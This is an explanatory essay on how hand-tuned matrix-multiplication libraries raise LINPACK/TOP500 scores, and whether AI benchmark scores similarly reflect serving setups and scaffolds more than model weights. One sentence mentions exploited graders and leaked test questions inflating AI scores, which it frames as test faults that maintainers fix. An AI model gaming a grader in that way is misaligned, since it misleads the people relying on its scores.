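# LINPACK, tuned matrix multiplication, and whether AI benchmark scores measure the model

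## The argument from LINPACK to AI scores

LINPACK is a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993, orders them by that speed alone. Developers of AI models also publish benchmark scores, usually the percentage of test questions a model answered correctly. The two kinds of score come from separate fields, but people who design AI tests look to supercomputer benchmarks. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) begins its review of earlier benchmarks with TOP500 and treats it as a source of lessons.

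Engineers tune the software underneath LINPACK by hand, which raises a machine's score without any change to the machine. Some people infer that a published AI score may also reflect the software around the model more than the model itself. Whether that follows depends largely on what each score measures.

### What LINPACK measures

According to Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, the benchmark measures a computer's "floating-point rate of execution", meaning how many additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers it completes per second. The computer solves Ax = b for x, where the matrix A and the vector b are filled with random numbers. In the version that TOP500 uses, the tester may choose the number of equations, n, and the software. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) defines the score as a standard operation count, 2n³/3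 + 2n², divided by the running time. This count stays the same however many operations the computer actually performs. For n = 1,000 the count is about 669 million, so a computer that takes one second scores 669 million operations per second. If different software halves the time on the same computer, the score doubles to 1,337 million. The program also substitutes x back into the equations, and the result is valid only if the error is as small as 64-bit arithmetic should leave it.

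TOP500 lists two speeds for each machine: Rmax, the speed it reached on the benchmark, and Rpeak, its theoretical maximum, which is the number of operations its hardware can do per clock cycle multiplied by the cycles per second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, an Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second), about 80 per cent of its Rpeak of 2.736. LineShine still held first place in November with the same score, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

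Most of these results come from a program called HPL (High-Performance Linpack). HPL leaves its matrix arithmetic to the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of routines for vectors and matrices. The standard specifies what each routine computes but not how, so vendors can write their own versions for their own chips. The relevant routine is gemm, short for general matrix multiply, which computes C ← αAB + βC for matrices A, B and C and numbers α and β. DGEMM is its 64-bit version. Dongarra and colleagues attribute HPL's wide use to the fact that vendors supply the matrix-matrix routines, which are "very well tuned for a given computer system".

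### What an AI capability benchmark measures

An AI capability benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is the share of tasks that the model gets right. GPQA-Diamond is a simple example, with 198 multiple-choice science questions that have four options each. Other benchmarks give the model a job to do on a computer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which is to repair a reported fault in a Python project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment and a script that tests the outcome. Time matters only as a limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and finishing sooner does not raise a model's pass rate.

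LINPACK therefore scores how fast a machine does a fixed task, while an AI capability benchmark scores how many tasks a model answers correctly.

### From the weights to a percentage

This example follows a single fault report from SWE-bench Verified. The model is a file of weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has billions of them. The file does nothing by itself. To continue a text, a computer has to multiply the weights, arranged as matrices, by other numbers that represent the text so far. This produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

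A kernel is a small routine that does the heavy arithmetic of a program, and programmers usually write it for one type of chip. Gemm, the matrix multiplication routine in a vendor's BLAS, is a kernel. Running a language model, like running LINPACK, mostly means calling gemm kernels, but language models typically use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers.

The inference engine is the software that runs a trained model. It loads the weights, then repeatedly calls the kernels, picks a token and adds it to the text until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Epoch AI lists the choice of engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, among the reasons a model's score differs between hosts. The engine also has settings, such as temperature, which controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Epoch AI compared four public programs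 for running GPQA-Diamond and found a default temperature of 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. The engine, kernels, chips, number precision and settings together make up the serving setup, which is everything between the published weights and the output. This setup often belongs to a provider, a company that hosts the model and answers requests over the network.

All this produces only text, and fixing a fault in a Python project also requires opening files and running commands. The scaffold does that. It is the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries, and many sources call it a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its work in order. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a list of tools and the record of previous steps. It then reads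 the model's output as a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a malformed string. If the request is to open a file, the scaffold opens it and puts the contents into the next prompt. It compresses the record when it grows long, and stops after some number of steps. GPQA-Diamond uses hardly any scaffold, just a template around the question and its four options. The word "harness" can be ambiguous, because Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "evaluation harness" to mean the machinery that runs the whole test and adds up the marks.

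The last part is the grader, the logic that decides whether an attempt counts. For the fault report, it runs the project's own tests and passes the attempt only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that used to work has broken. For GPQA-Diamond, a few lines of code pick out the letter of the chosen option. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers often make several attempts at each task and average the results. One commonly published score is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves on the first try. With 500 fault reports, each is worth 0.2 percentage points. The number of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems.

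### The premises

Tuning means changing software to raise a score while the thing under test, machine or model, stays the same. Capability is what a model can do under a stated setup and budget, although people disagree about whether the setup belongs in the definition at all. In these terms the argument goes:

1. Almost all the work in LINPACK is gemm.
2. Tuning gemm moves the score while the machine stays the same.
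3. So LINPACK scores reflect the library more than the machine.
4. AI scores depend on tuned kernels and scaffolds in the same way.

Conclusion: AI scores reflect tuning more than capability.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting operations, and Premise 2 by running HPL on the same machine with different BLAS libraries. The rules allow this, since TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that users may optimise the software to get the best performance out of a given machine. Premise 3 is meant to follow from these two, but it adds the words "more than", so anyone who defends it needs a way to compare the library's share of a score with the machine's. Premise 4 extends the pattern to AI, and whether it holds depends mostly on the phrase "in the same way".

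Leaked test questions and exploited graders can also inflate an AI score, but they are faults in the test rather than tuning. Terminal-Bench's maintainers deal with them by dropping tasks that have public solutions and correcting the graders.

### Three readings of "tuning"

Premise 4 can be about any of three kinds of software, and evidence on one of them does not carry over to the others.

The closest match to LINPACK is the arithmetic kernel, because the routine is often literally a gemm. When an engineer writes a faster kernel for a new chip, the model's weights stay the same and the answers arrive sooner. A correctness score changes only if the answers change. This can happen because computers round as they calculate, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can return a slightly different sum. That slightly changes the probabilities for the next token and perhaps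 occasionally the token itself. On this reading, premise 4 depends on how often such a difference makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right.

Others may mean the whole serving setup, which includes the kernels, the engine, the length limit on answers, the handling of settings, and quantisation (storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time). Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each, and every model's score varied by provider, in many cases for mundane reasons. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case, an intermediary service failed to pass the reasoning-level setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss model to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried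 failed requests up to three times and then marked them as wrong, so its scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. These faults lower scores, whereas tuning would raise them, but they still bear on the premise because the software changes the score while the weights stay the same.

Published claims about the scaffold come closest to the argument's conclusion. Anthropic states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends treating a benchmark score as the outcome of a "model-harness pairing". *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes three levels by how much the scaffold does. At one end, the scaffold performs every critical step and the model fills in templates. In the middle, the scaffold handles the mechanical chores and the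 model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the other end, the model does everything, including submitting the results. The paper argues that nobody can interpret a score without knowing the level.

Two works compare the scaffold's effect with the model's. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical study of results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, finds that the gain from picking the best scaffold is comparable to the gain from picking the best model. Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that the scaffold is "often a stronger determinant of agent performance than the model it wraps". They restrict this claim to long tasks, with many steps of tool use and error recovery, and to leading models of comparable strength. They say an experiment would refute it if it varied models and scaffolds separately on long tasks and found that the choice of model made the larger difference.

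## Why matrix multiplication dominates LINPACK

Premise 1 is that almost all the work in LINPACK is gemm. This was not true of the original benchmark, which did not call gemm. In HPL, gemm accounts for almost all the arithmetic operations but a smaller share of the running time.

### From a users' guide to the TOP500

LINPACK began as a package of Fortran routines for solving systems of linear equations. An appendix to its 1979 users' guide listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that readers could estimate the time for their own problems. The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, so a reader with 500 equations would multiply the listed time by 125. According to Dongarra and colleagues, the appendix used 100 equations, which make a matrix of 10,000 numbers, because computers had little memory.

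Jack Dongarra, who co-wrote the guide, kept adding computers to the list, "more as a hobby than anything else", and by 2002 it covered more than 1,300. Separately, Hans Meuer had published yearly counts of vector supercomputers (machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers) by manufacturer since 1986. Those counts became less useful as the speed gap between the largest and smallest supercomputers grew. In 1993 the TOP500 list replaced them and ranked individual machines instead.

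### Three versions and their rules

By then the benchmark had three versions. All of them include the accuracy check, but they differ in what the tester may change.

| Version | Number of equations | What the tester may change | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| n=100 | 100 | Compiler settings only | 1979 |
| n=1000 | 1,000 | The solver, in any language | 1986 |
| Highly parallel (used by TOP500) | Any | The solver and the problem size | 1991 |

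In the n=100 version, the tester may not change anything in the Fortran source code, including the comments. The n=1000 version, also known as "best effort", lets the tester replace the whole solver, as long as the standard program still generates the matrix and checks the answer. The highly parallel version exists because 1,000 equations are too few to keep a machine with hundreds or thousands of processors busy. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, calls the small problem size the "basic flaw" in using the earlier tests on such machines. HPL is a program for the highly parallel version.

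The same processor can score very differently under different rules. In Dongarra's 1993 tables, one processor of a Cray C90 reaches 387 million operations per second at n=100 and 874 million at n=1000, against a theoretical peak of 952 million. Dongarra (2001), a later edition of the same report, lists a wider gap for one processor of an NEC SX-6, with 1,161 million at n=100 and 7,575 million at n=1000, against a peak of 8,000 million. The larger problem and the freedom to replace the solver both contribute to these gaps, but the tables don't show how much each contributes.

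Dongarra and colleagues report that the n=100 program spends over 90 per cent of its time in a single routine, DAXPY, which multiplies a vector by a number and adds the result to another vector (y ← αx + y). Testers can't swap in gemm, because the source code is fixed. The 1979 package couldn't have called a standard gemm either, because the BLAS gained its matrix-matrix routines only in 1990. So premise 1 is false for the n=100 version. For n=1000, whether it is true depends on the solver the tester chooses, and for HPL it is true because of how the program arranges the calculation.

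### LU factorisation in blocks

HPL uses Gaussian elimination, the method that schools teach for two equations. For example, with 4x + 2y = 14 and 2x + 3y = 13, subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 2y = 6, so y = 3. The first equation then gives x = 2. With n equations, the computer removes the first variable from all the equations below the first, then the second variable from all those below the second, and so on. It records the multipliers (here, one half) in a matrix L, which has only zeros above its diagonal. The coefficients of the remaining equations form a matrix U, which has only zeros below its diagonal. Multiplying L by U gives back the original matrix A, so the method is called LU factorisation.

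Before removing each variable, the computer finds the equation in which that variable has the largest coefficient and moves that equation to the top. This step, called partial pivoting, keeps the multipliers at 1 or below, which limits the growth of rounding errors. It also requires HPL to swap rows throughout the run, and on a large machine those rows are often stored on different computers.

The simplest program removes one variable at a time, and that is what produces the DAXPY calls in the n=100 version. HPL instead handles NB variables together, where NB is the block size. It divides the matrix into four parts:

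A = [A₁₁ A₁₂; A₂₁ A₂₂]

A₁₁ is the NB × NB block in the top left corner. A₁₂ is the strip to its right, A₂₁ is the strip below it, and A₂₂ is the rest. Each step of the main loop goes as follows.

1. HPL factors the panel, which is the leftmost NB columns (A₁₁ and A₂₁). It does this with ordinary elimination and pivoting, and obtains L₁₁, L₂₁ and U₁₁.
2. It sends the finished panel to the other processors and makes the same row swaps in the rest of the matrix.
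3. It solves L₁₁U₁₂ = A₁₂ for U₁₂, a block row of the final matrix U. This is quick because L₁₁ is triangular, so each unknown follows from the ones before it.
4. It updates the rest of the matrix: A₂₂ ← A₂₂ − L₂₁U₁₂.

The last of these is a gemm, C ← αAB + βC with α = −1 and β = 1. HPL then treats the updated A₂₂ as a new, smaller matrix and starts again, until no columns remain. A final round of substitution gives x.

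The block method does essentially the same arithmetic as removing one variable at a time, but it postpones most of it. HPL saves up the changes to A₂₂ from NB variables and makes them all in one matrix multiplication, instead of changing every number in A₂₂ after each variable.

### Why gemm can run close to peak speed

Postponing the arithmetic helps because a processor can usually multiply and add numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory. Its speed therefore depends on how many operations it can do for each number it moves. The table shows this ratio for one routine of each type in the BLAS, with vectors of length n and n-by-n matrices.

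| Routine | Operations | Numbers moved to or from memory | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAXPY (vector and vector) | 2n | 3n | 2/3 |
| DGEMV (matrix and vector) | about 2n² | about n² | 2 |
| DGEMM (matrix and matrix) | about 2n³ | about 4n² | n/2 |

DAXPY loads two numbers and stores one for every multiplication and addition, however long the vectors are. Gemm does about n³ operations on about n² numbers, so it does more operations per number as the matrices grow. At n = 1,000, it does 500 operations for each number moved. In HPL's update, the relevant size is the block size NB, because each number in A₂₂ takes part in 2·NB operations between being loaded and stored.

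The figures in the last row are what gemm could achieve, but a naive program would still fetch the same numbers repeatedly. A tuned gemm avoids this by working on pieces of the matrices that fit in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. UT Austin's *Goto's algorithm and BLIS* describes the version Kazushige Goto wrote in the early 2000s. He ordered the loops so that a block of the matrix A stays in the second-level cache while the processor uses it, and he wrote the innermost loops in assembly language, the processor's own instructions.

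Dongarra and colleagues list a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 at 23.5 per cent of its theoretical peak on the n=100 benchmark and 46 per cent on the n=1000 benchmark, while DGEMM alone reaches 69 per cent. A complete solution runs at a lower rate than DGEMM because it also includes panel factorizations, row swaps and triangular solves.

Even the fastest machines run much more slowly on a benchmark that reuses little data. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradients), which stresses main memory bandwidth. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but Xinhua gives its score as 22.00 petaflop/s, which is 1 per cent of its HPL speed.

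### The share of operations outside gemm

The block method also makes it possible to count how much arithmetic gemm does. Suppose that at some step the remaining matrix is m by m, with m much larger than NB.

- Factoring the panel takes about m·NB² operations. The computer removes NB variables, and each removal changes on average half of the panel's m·NB numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each.
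- Solving for the block row takes about m·NB² operations, because each of its roughly m columns needs about NB².
- The gemm update takes about 2·m²·NB operations, or 2·NB for each of roughly m² numbers.

There are N/NB steps for a matrix of size N, and m falls steadily from N to NB. The average of m is about N/2 and the average of m² is about N²/3. Adding up all the steps gives:

panels and block rows: 2 · NB² · (N/2) · (N/NB) = NB·N²

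gemm: 2 · NB · (N²/3) · (N/NB) = 2N³/3

The gemm total matches the leading term of the official operation count. Dividing the first total by the second gives the share of operations outside gemm:

NB·N² ÷ (2N³/3) = 1.5 · NB/N

For N = 1,000 and NB = 50, about 7.5 per cent of the operations are outside gemm. Adding up the 20 steps without the approximations gives 7.4 per cent, or 49 million of 667 million operations. Gemm's share falls during the run, from 95 per cent in the first step (90 million of 95 million operations) to 43 per cent in the nineteenth, when the remaining matrix has only 100 rows. The last step has no gemm update because nothing remains to the right of the panel. These late steps hardly affect the total because they contain so little arithmetic.

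The formula somewhat overstates the work left for other routines. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* explains that the program can divide each panel into narrower panels and use matrix multiplication on those too, so part of the panel work is also gemm.

Testers choose both the matrix size, N, and the block size, NB. Netlib's FAQ recommends using the largest matrix that fits in memory, leaving some room for the operating system, and trying block sizes between 32 and 256. Blocks that are too small prevent gemm from reusing enough data, and blocks that are too large leave some processors idle while others are still working. For four computers with 256 megabytes of memory each, the FAQ suggests N = 10,000. The share outside gemm would then be between 0.5 and 3.8 per cent.

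On a modern supercomputer, the share of operations outside gemm is almost zero. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, came fourth in the November 2026 TOP500 list. In *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) report that its record run used N = 28,773,888 and NB = 384. (This is the Goto who wrote the cache-based gemm.) The matrix alone takes up about 6.6 petabytes. The formula gives 1.5 × 384 ÷ 28,773,888, or about 0.00002, so only 0.002 per cent of the operations fall outside gemm. This count depends on TOP500's ban on multiplication methods that use fewer operations, such as Strassen's.

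### Operations and running time

Aurora's run needed about 1.6 × 10²² operations, which take about 4.4 hours at its score of 1.012 exaflop/s. The operations outside gemm would take about a third of a second at that speed.

In practice the other phases take far longer than that. Panel factorisation is slow for its size because the processors have to communicate to choose a pivot row for each column before continuing. Sending panels and swapping rows add nothing to the operation count because they involve no arithmetic, but they use the network and take time. Goto and colleagues describe how the time for each phase depends on m, the size of the remaining matrix. Gemm time is proportional to m²·NB, while the time for broadcasts and row swaps is proportional to m·NB. When m has fallen to a tenth of its original value, a gemm update takes a hundredth of its original time, but a row swap still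 takes a tenth.

The engineers also timed the phases during the run, which used 9,234 of Aurora's nodes (separate computers, each with two CPUs and six GPUs). On Aurora the GPUs do the gemm while the CPUs factor panels and handle the row swaps, and HPL overlaps these jobs where it can. In the early steps gemm took the most time. As the remaining matrix shrank, gemm began to take less time than the row swaps, and from then on the network limited the speed. The machine's speed dropped at about the same point. The engineers had arranged the processes to delay this crossover as long as possible.

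Communication between nodes lowers the score. A single Aurora node, which needs no network, reached 139 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) on a smaller matrix. At that rate, 9,234 nodes would have reached 1.28 exaflop/s, but the actual result was 78.8 per cent of that. Goto and colleagues caution that uneven loads and the difference in matrix size also contribute to the shortfall.

The bottleneck phase depends on the machine. On Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it is panel factorisation rather than row swaps. Goto and colleagues relate this to where the network cards connect. Frontier's connect to its GPUs, whereas Aurora's connect to its CPUs, so Aurora's row swaps have to go through the CPUs.

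Chalmers and colleagues, who work on AMD's version of HPL, give a more detailed breakdown for a single node of the same design as Frontier's. They solved 256,000 equations with NB = 512, which makes 500 steps. For roughly the first half of the steps, the GPUs were always busy and spent 95 per cent of their time on gemm. Panel factorisation and communication ran in the background and added nothing to the running time, and the node ran at about 175 teraflop/s. After that, the updates were too short to cover the other phases, and the average for the whole run fell to 153 teraflop/s, 78 per cent of the rate gemm reaches by itself.

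Halfway through the steps, the remaining matrix has half as many rows and columns, so only one eighth of the arithmetic is left. Yet that last eighth took about a quarter of the running time.

Gemm's share of the time can also be well below its share of the operations on an ordinary server without GPUs. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) measured HPL on a computer with two Intel Xeon processors, excluding the time spent setting up the problem and checking the result. Gemm took 76.81 per cent of the time, all other BLAS routines took 0.14 per cent, and code outside the BLAS took almost all of the remaining 23 per cent. HPL still spent by far the largest share of its time in gemm of the 77 supercomputing benchmarks in the study, for which the average was 3.5 per cent.

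Premise 1 is therefore true of HPL's operations, but for its running time "almost all" should be "most". The share of time spent in gemm limits how much a faster gemm can raise the score. On the Xeon computer, doubling the speed of gemm and changing nothing else would multiply the score by about 1.6. Even an infinitely fast gemm would multiply it by only 4.3, because the other 23 per cent of the running time would remain.

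## How far a better library moves a LINPACK score

Tuning gemm can change a machine's LINPACK score without any change to the machine. The clearest case is a cluster at the University at Buffalo. *Writing the Fastest Code, by Hand, for Fun* (Markoff, 2005) reports that its speed rose from 1.5 to 2 trillion operations per second when computer scientists there installed Kazushige Goto's BLAS library. That raised the score by a third. The cluster's theoretical limit was 3 trillion, so later tuning could have raised the score by at most another 50 percent.

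### The Buffalo cluster

TOP500's *University at Buffalo, SUNY, Center for Computational Res.* lists the cluster, named Joplin, with 600 Pentium 4 Xeon processors, an Rmax of 2,004 billion operations per second and an Rpeak of 2,880 billion. It reached 69.6 per cent of its peak, so its score could have risen by at most a further factor of 1.44 on the same hardware. Williams (2002), in the Buffalo News, put the cluster's list price at $3 million. To get the same gain from hardware, the university would have needed at least 200 more processors, at a list price of about $1 million.

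Gemm must have sped up by at least a third, and probably by more. A run that is a third faster takes three quarters of the original time. If gemm had taken 77 per cent of the original time, as it did on the Xeon server described earlier, and the rest of the run took as long as before, gemm's time would have had to fall to 52 per cent of the original total, making it almost 1.5 times as fast.

TOP500's record keepers phoned Buffalo because they doubted the speed. Their doubt is understandable. In the 2002 table by Dongarra and colleagues, gemm alone reaches 64 to 69 per cent of peak on two Pentium 4 processors. Buffalo's complete run, which also included network traffic and panel factorisation, reached a slightly higher percentage.

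The gain of a third partly reflects how poor Buffalo's old library was, but Markoff doesn't name that library. The network mattered too. A smaller Buffalo cluster of the same Dell servers reached only 34 per cent of its peak using Gigabit Ethernet instead of Myrinet, a faster network for clusters. Ethernet can't be the whole reason, because a later Ethernet cluster at the university reached 59 per cent.

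### What Goto changed in gemm

In 1994 Goto bought a workstation with an Alpha processor and couldn't understand why it was so slow. He later bought a second Alpha machine and raised its speed from 44 to 78 per cent of peak by rewriting the crucial routines.

Goto's gemm keeps a block of the matrix A in the second-level cache. Goto and van de Geijn explain in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* that older designs assumed the block would be in the first-level cache, which is the fastest and smallest. A larger block allows more operations per number moved, about 2b/3 for a block of b by b numbers by their formula.

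The Pentium 4s in the 2002 table have 8 kilobytes of first-level data cache, enough for 1,024 numbers of 64 bits. A block in that cache could therefore be at most 32 by 32, which gives about 21 operations per number moved. Goto saw that the processor could read a larger block from the second-level cache almost as fast as it could use the numbers.

The second-level cache has a limit of its own. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor keeps a small table, the TLB (translation look-aside buffer), to convert recently used ones into physical locations. When an address is missing from the TLB, the processor stops and waits. On a Pentium 4 with 2 megabytes of second-level cache, the TLB covered only about 256 kilobytes. That still allows a block of up to 181 by 181, or about 120 operations per number moved. (In practice the block has to be smaller, since parts of B and C need room as well.)

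A block of a large matrix is also scattered across memory, so it uses far more TLB entries than its size requires. Goto's routine first copies the block into one contiguous array, a step called packing. The copy adds little time because the processor has to bring those numbers into the cache anyway.

According to HPCwire, Goto would write 2,000 to 3,000 lines of code to replace a handful. His innermost loops were in assembly language, but so were those of every library that he and van de Geijn timed against his, so assembly language alone doesn't explain his lead. One of those libraries was ATLAS, a program from Dongarra's group that tests thousands of variants on each chip and keeps the fastest. Dongarra told Markoff that people who wanted the fastest code should still turn to Goto.

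### The usual gain

Buffalo's result was unusually large. According to the HPCwire article, Goto's library typically improved LINPACK scores by "several percent". The article came from the University of Texas, which employed Goto and had no obvious reason to understate his work. Robert van de Geijn, his colleague there, recalled a gain of about 10 per cent within a month or so of Goto starting work on Intel's Pentium 4 and Itanium chips.

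The same article says that some scientific applications ran up to 50 per cent faster. LINPACK gains less, even though it spends so much of its time in gemm, probably because people who submit LINPACK scores already use a good vendor library, while an ordinary application may be running on a poor one.

The vendors also caught up. Goto and van de Geijn note that Intel's and IBM's libraries had adopted very similar techniques. Smith and van de Geijn write in *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2019) that Goto's algorithm had guided practical versions of gemm for almost two decades. *Co-Design of the Dense Linear Algebra Software Stack for Multicore Processors* (2023) traces OpenBLAS, the AMD and Arm libraries, and possibly Intel's to the same design. Switching between these libraries should now change a score much less than switching libraries did at Buffalo, at least on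 ordinary processors.

### Other machines that gained speed

Netlib's FAQ lists the top LINPACK scores by year, and a few machines appear twice with the same processors and clock speed but different scores. The table shows three of these machines alongside Buffalo. The last column is the theoretical peak divided by the later score.

| Machine | Version | Earlier score (per second) | Later score (per second) | Gain | Room left |
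|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo cluster | Highly parallel | 1.5 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.33× | 1.44× |
| Fujitsu VP2600/10, 1990–91 | n=1000 | 2.92 billion | 4.01 billion | 1.37× | 1.25× |
| ASCI White, 2000–01 | Highly parallel | 4.94 trillion | 7.23 trillion | 1.46× | 1.54× |
| Cray-1, 1979–83 | n=100 | 3.4 million | 12 million | 3.5× | 13× |

The Fujitsu gain most likely came from a better solver, because the number of equations was fixed at 1,000. On ASCI White, an IBM supercomputer, the testers also increased the problem from 430,000 equations to 518,096, and a larger problem raises the score by itself.

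The Cray-1 has by far the largest gain. Netlib lists no reason for it, but the most likely cause is the way the Cray compiler handled DAXPY, the vector routine that takes up most of the n=100 program's time. Gemm didn't contribute, because the n=100 program doesn't call it.

The standard Fortran version of DAXPY was "unrolled", meaning that each pass through the loop handled several numbers instead of one. This saves work on most processors. *Unrolling loops in Fortran* (Dongarra and Hinds, 1979) found that it made DAXPY 27 per cent faster on an IBM 370/195. A Cray-1, however, gets its speed from vector instructions, and the compiler has to recognise that a loop can use them. Dongarra and colleagues explain that unrolling can prevent the compiler from recognising this, so the machine handles the numbers one at a time. By the mid-1980s, entries for Cray and NEC vector machines carried the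 note "Rolled BLAS", meaning that the testers had gone back to plain loops. A better compiler may also have contributed to these machines' scores.

Such a large gain was possible because the Cray-1 started so far below its limit. It could do one addition and one multiplication every 12.5 nanoseconds, a peak of 160 million operations per second, and the gain took it from 2 per cent of that peak to 7.5 per cent. *Squeezing the most out of an algorithm in Cray Fortran* (1984) cites an LU factorisation in assembly language that ran at 107 million operations per second on a Cray 1-S, which was nearly the same hardware.

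Rearranging the calculation can increase speed more than writing routines in assembly language. *Block-mode Linear Algebra*, a Usenet post from 1990, compares three programs for the 1,000-equation problem on a Cray. Plain Fortran with unrolled loops ran at 57 million operations per second, and Cray's own library, with BLAS routines in assembly language, ran at 145 million. A third program, written entirely in Fortran, reached 245 million by working on eight columns at a time, which kept numbers in the processor's registers longer.

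### Rpeak as a ceiling

Netlib describes the theoretical peak as a sort of "speed of light" for a computer, a rate that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed. A better library can recover speed that worse software was wasting, but it can't make the hardware exceed that peak. Tuning can therefore multiply a score by at most Rpeak (the theoretical peak) divided by Rmax (the measured score).

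This ceiling depends on the benchmark's rules. Without the ban on Strassen's method, a program could score above Rpeak by doing fewer operations than the official count. The 64-bit requirement matters even more. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets programs do most of the arithmetic at lower precision and then correct the answer. Goto and colleagues report 11.64 exaflop/s on it for Aurora, nearly six times the machine's 64-bit peak.

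Gemm tuning alone can't reach the ceiling, because HPL also has to factor panels and move data. The first three columns of figures below come from the 2002 table by Dongarra and colleagues. The last is an estimate of the HPL score if gemm ran at full peak speed and everything else took as long as before.

| Processor | DGEMM | LINPACK 1000 | HPL | HPL with a perfect gemm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 550 MHz | 73% | 59% | 58% | 74% |
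| Pentium III, 933 MHz | 71% | 57% | 56% | 73% |
| Pentium 4, 1.7 GHz | 64% | 41% | not listed | – |
| Pentium 4, 2.53 GHz | 69% | 46% | not listed | – |
| IBM Power3, 375 MHz | 86% | 80% | 58% | 64% |
| IBM Power4, 1.3 GHz | 67% | 55% | 51% | 68% |

For the first row, suppose the run would take 1 hour at peak speed. At 58 per cent of peak, it takes 1.72 hours. Gemm, running at 73 per cent of peak, takes 1.37 of those hours, leaving 0.35 hours for everything else. If gemm ran at peak speed, the run would take 1.35 hours, which is 74 per cent of peak. The estimate is rough because it treats all the arithmetic as gemm and assumes that no two phases overlap.

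On these figures, a perfect gemm would raise the HPL score by only 10 per cent on the Power3, where gemm was already good, and by a third on the Power4. In every chip family except the Pentium 4, the newer chip reached a smaller share of its peak speed. Dongarra and colleagues attribute this partly to small first-level caches and partly to vendors' delays in tuning their libraries for new hardware. Tuning a library promptly for a new chip, as Goto did for the Pentium 4, can therefore recover the most speed.

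### The largest machines today

The five fastest machines in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) kept their order in the November list. They differ widely in how close they come to their peak speeds.

| Machine | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Share of peak | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80.4% | 1.24× |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64.1% | 1.56× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 2.056 | 65.8% | 1.52× |
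| Aurora | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51.1% | 1.96× |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 1.226 | 81.5% | 1.23× |

Aurora's 51.1 per cent does not mean that better software could nearly double its score, because its Rpeak includes the 64-bit speed of its CPUs, which the engineers deliberately used for coordination and panel work instead of gemm. Dividing 51.1 per cent by the 78.8 per cent scaling efficiency given earlier suggests that even a single node, with no network delays, runs at only about 65 per cent of its peak.

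The way a site calculates Rpeak also matters. TOP500 warns that it uses the CPU's advertised clock speed, although some chips can run faster. Frontier and HPC6, a machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni, use the same type of node, and their HPL speeds per core are within 2 per cent of each other. Yet HPC6 appears to reach 79 per cent of its peak and Frontier only 66 per cent, almost entirely because Frontier's listed peak per core is 17 per cent higher.

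Recent remeasurements also show that software now adds little once a large machine is running well. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, rose from 1.742 exaflop/s in TOP500's June 2025 announcement to 1.809 in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). HPE (2025), which built the machine, calls this a 4 per cent performance gain. But the number of cores also rose, from 11.04 to 11.34 million, so speed per core increased by only about 1 per cent.

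Aurora's score rose from 0.585 exaflop/s in November 2023 to 1.012 in May 2024, nearly all of it from using 9,234 nodes instead of 5,439. Speed per node rose by about 2 per cent. That figure may understate the engineers' work, because adding nodes usually lowers the speed of each one. Goto and colleagues couldn't test their changes one at a time on the full machine, so they don't say how much each contributed.

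Even so, the share of peak a machine reaches can decide its ranking. El Capitan has a higher Rpeak than LineShine but ranks second. To match LineShine, it would have to raise its score by 22 per cent, to 78 per cent of its peak. Buffalo gained more than that from one library, but El Capitan's last remeasurement raised its score per core by only about 1 per cent.

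## When tuning stops telling you about the machine

Premise 3 is that LINPACK scores reflect the library more than the machine. Buffalo's gain of a third doesn't prove this, because the people who use a computer run its library too. If their own programs speed up along with the benchmark, the higher score accurately reflects the machine's performance for them. Goto's library sped up some scientific applications even more than it did LINPACK. A score becomes misleading when a change raises it without speeding up users' programs.

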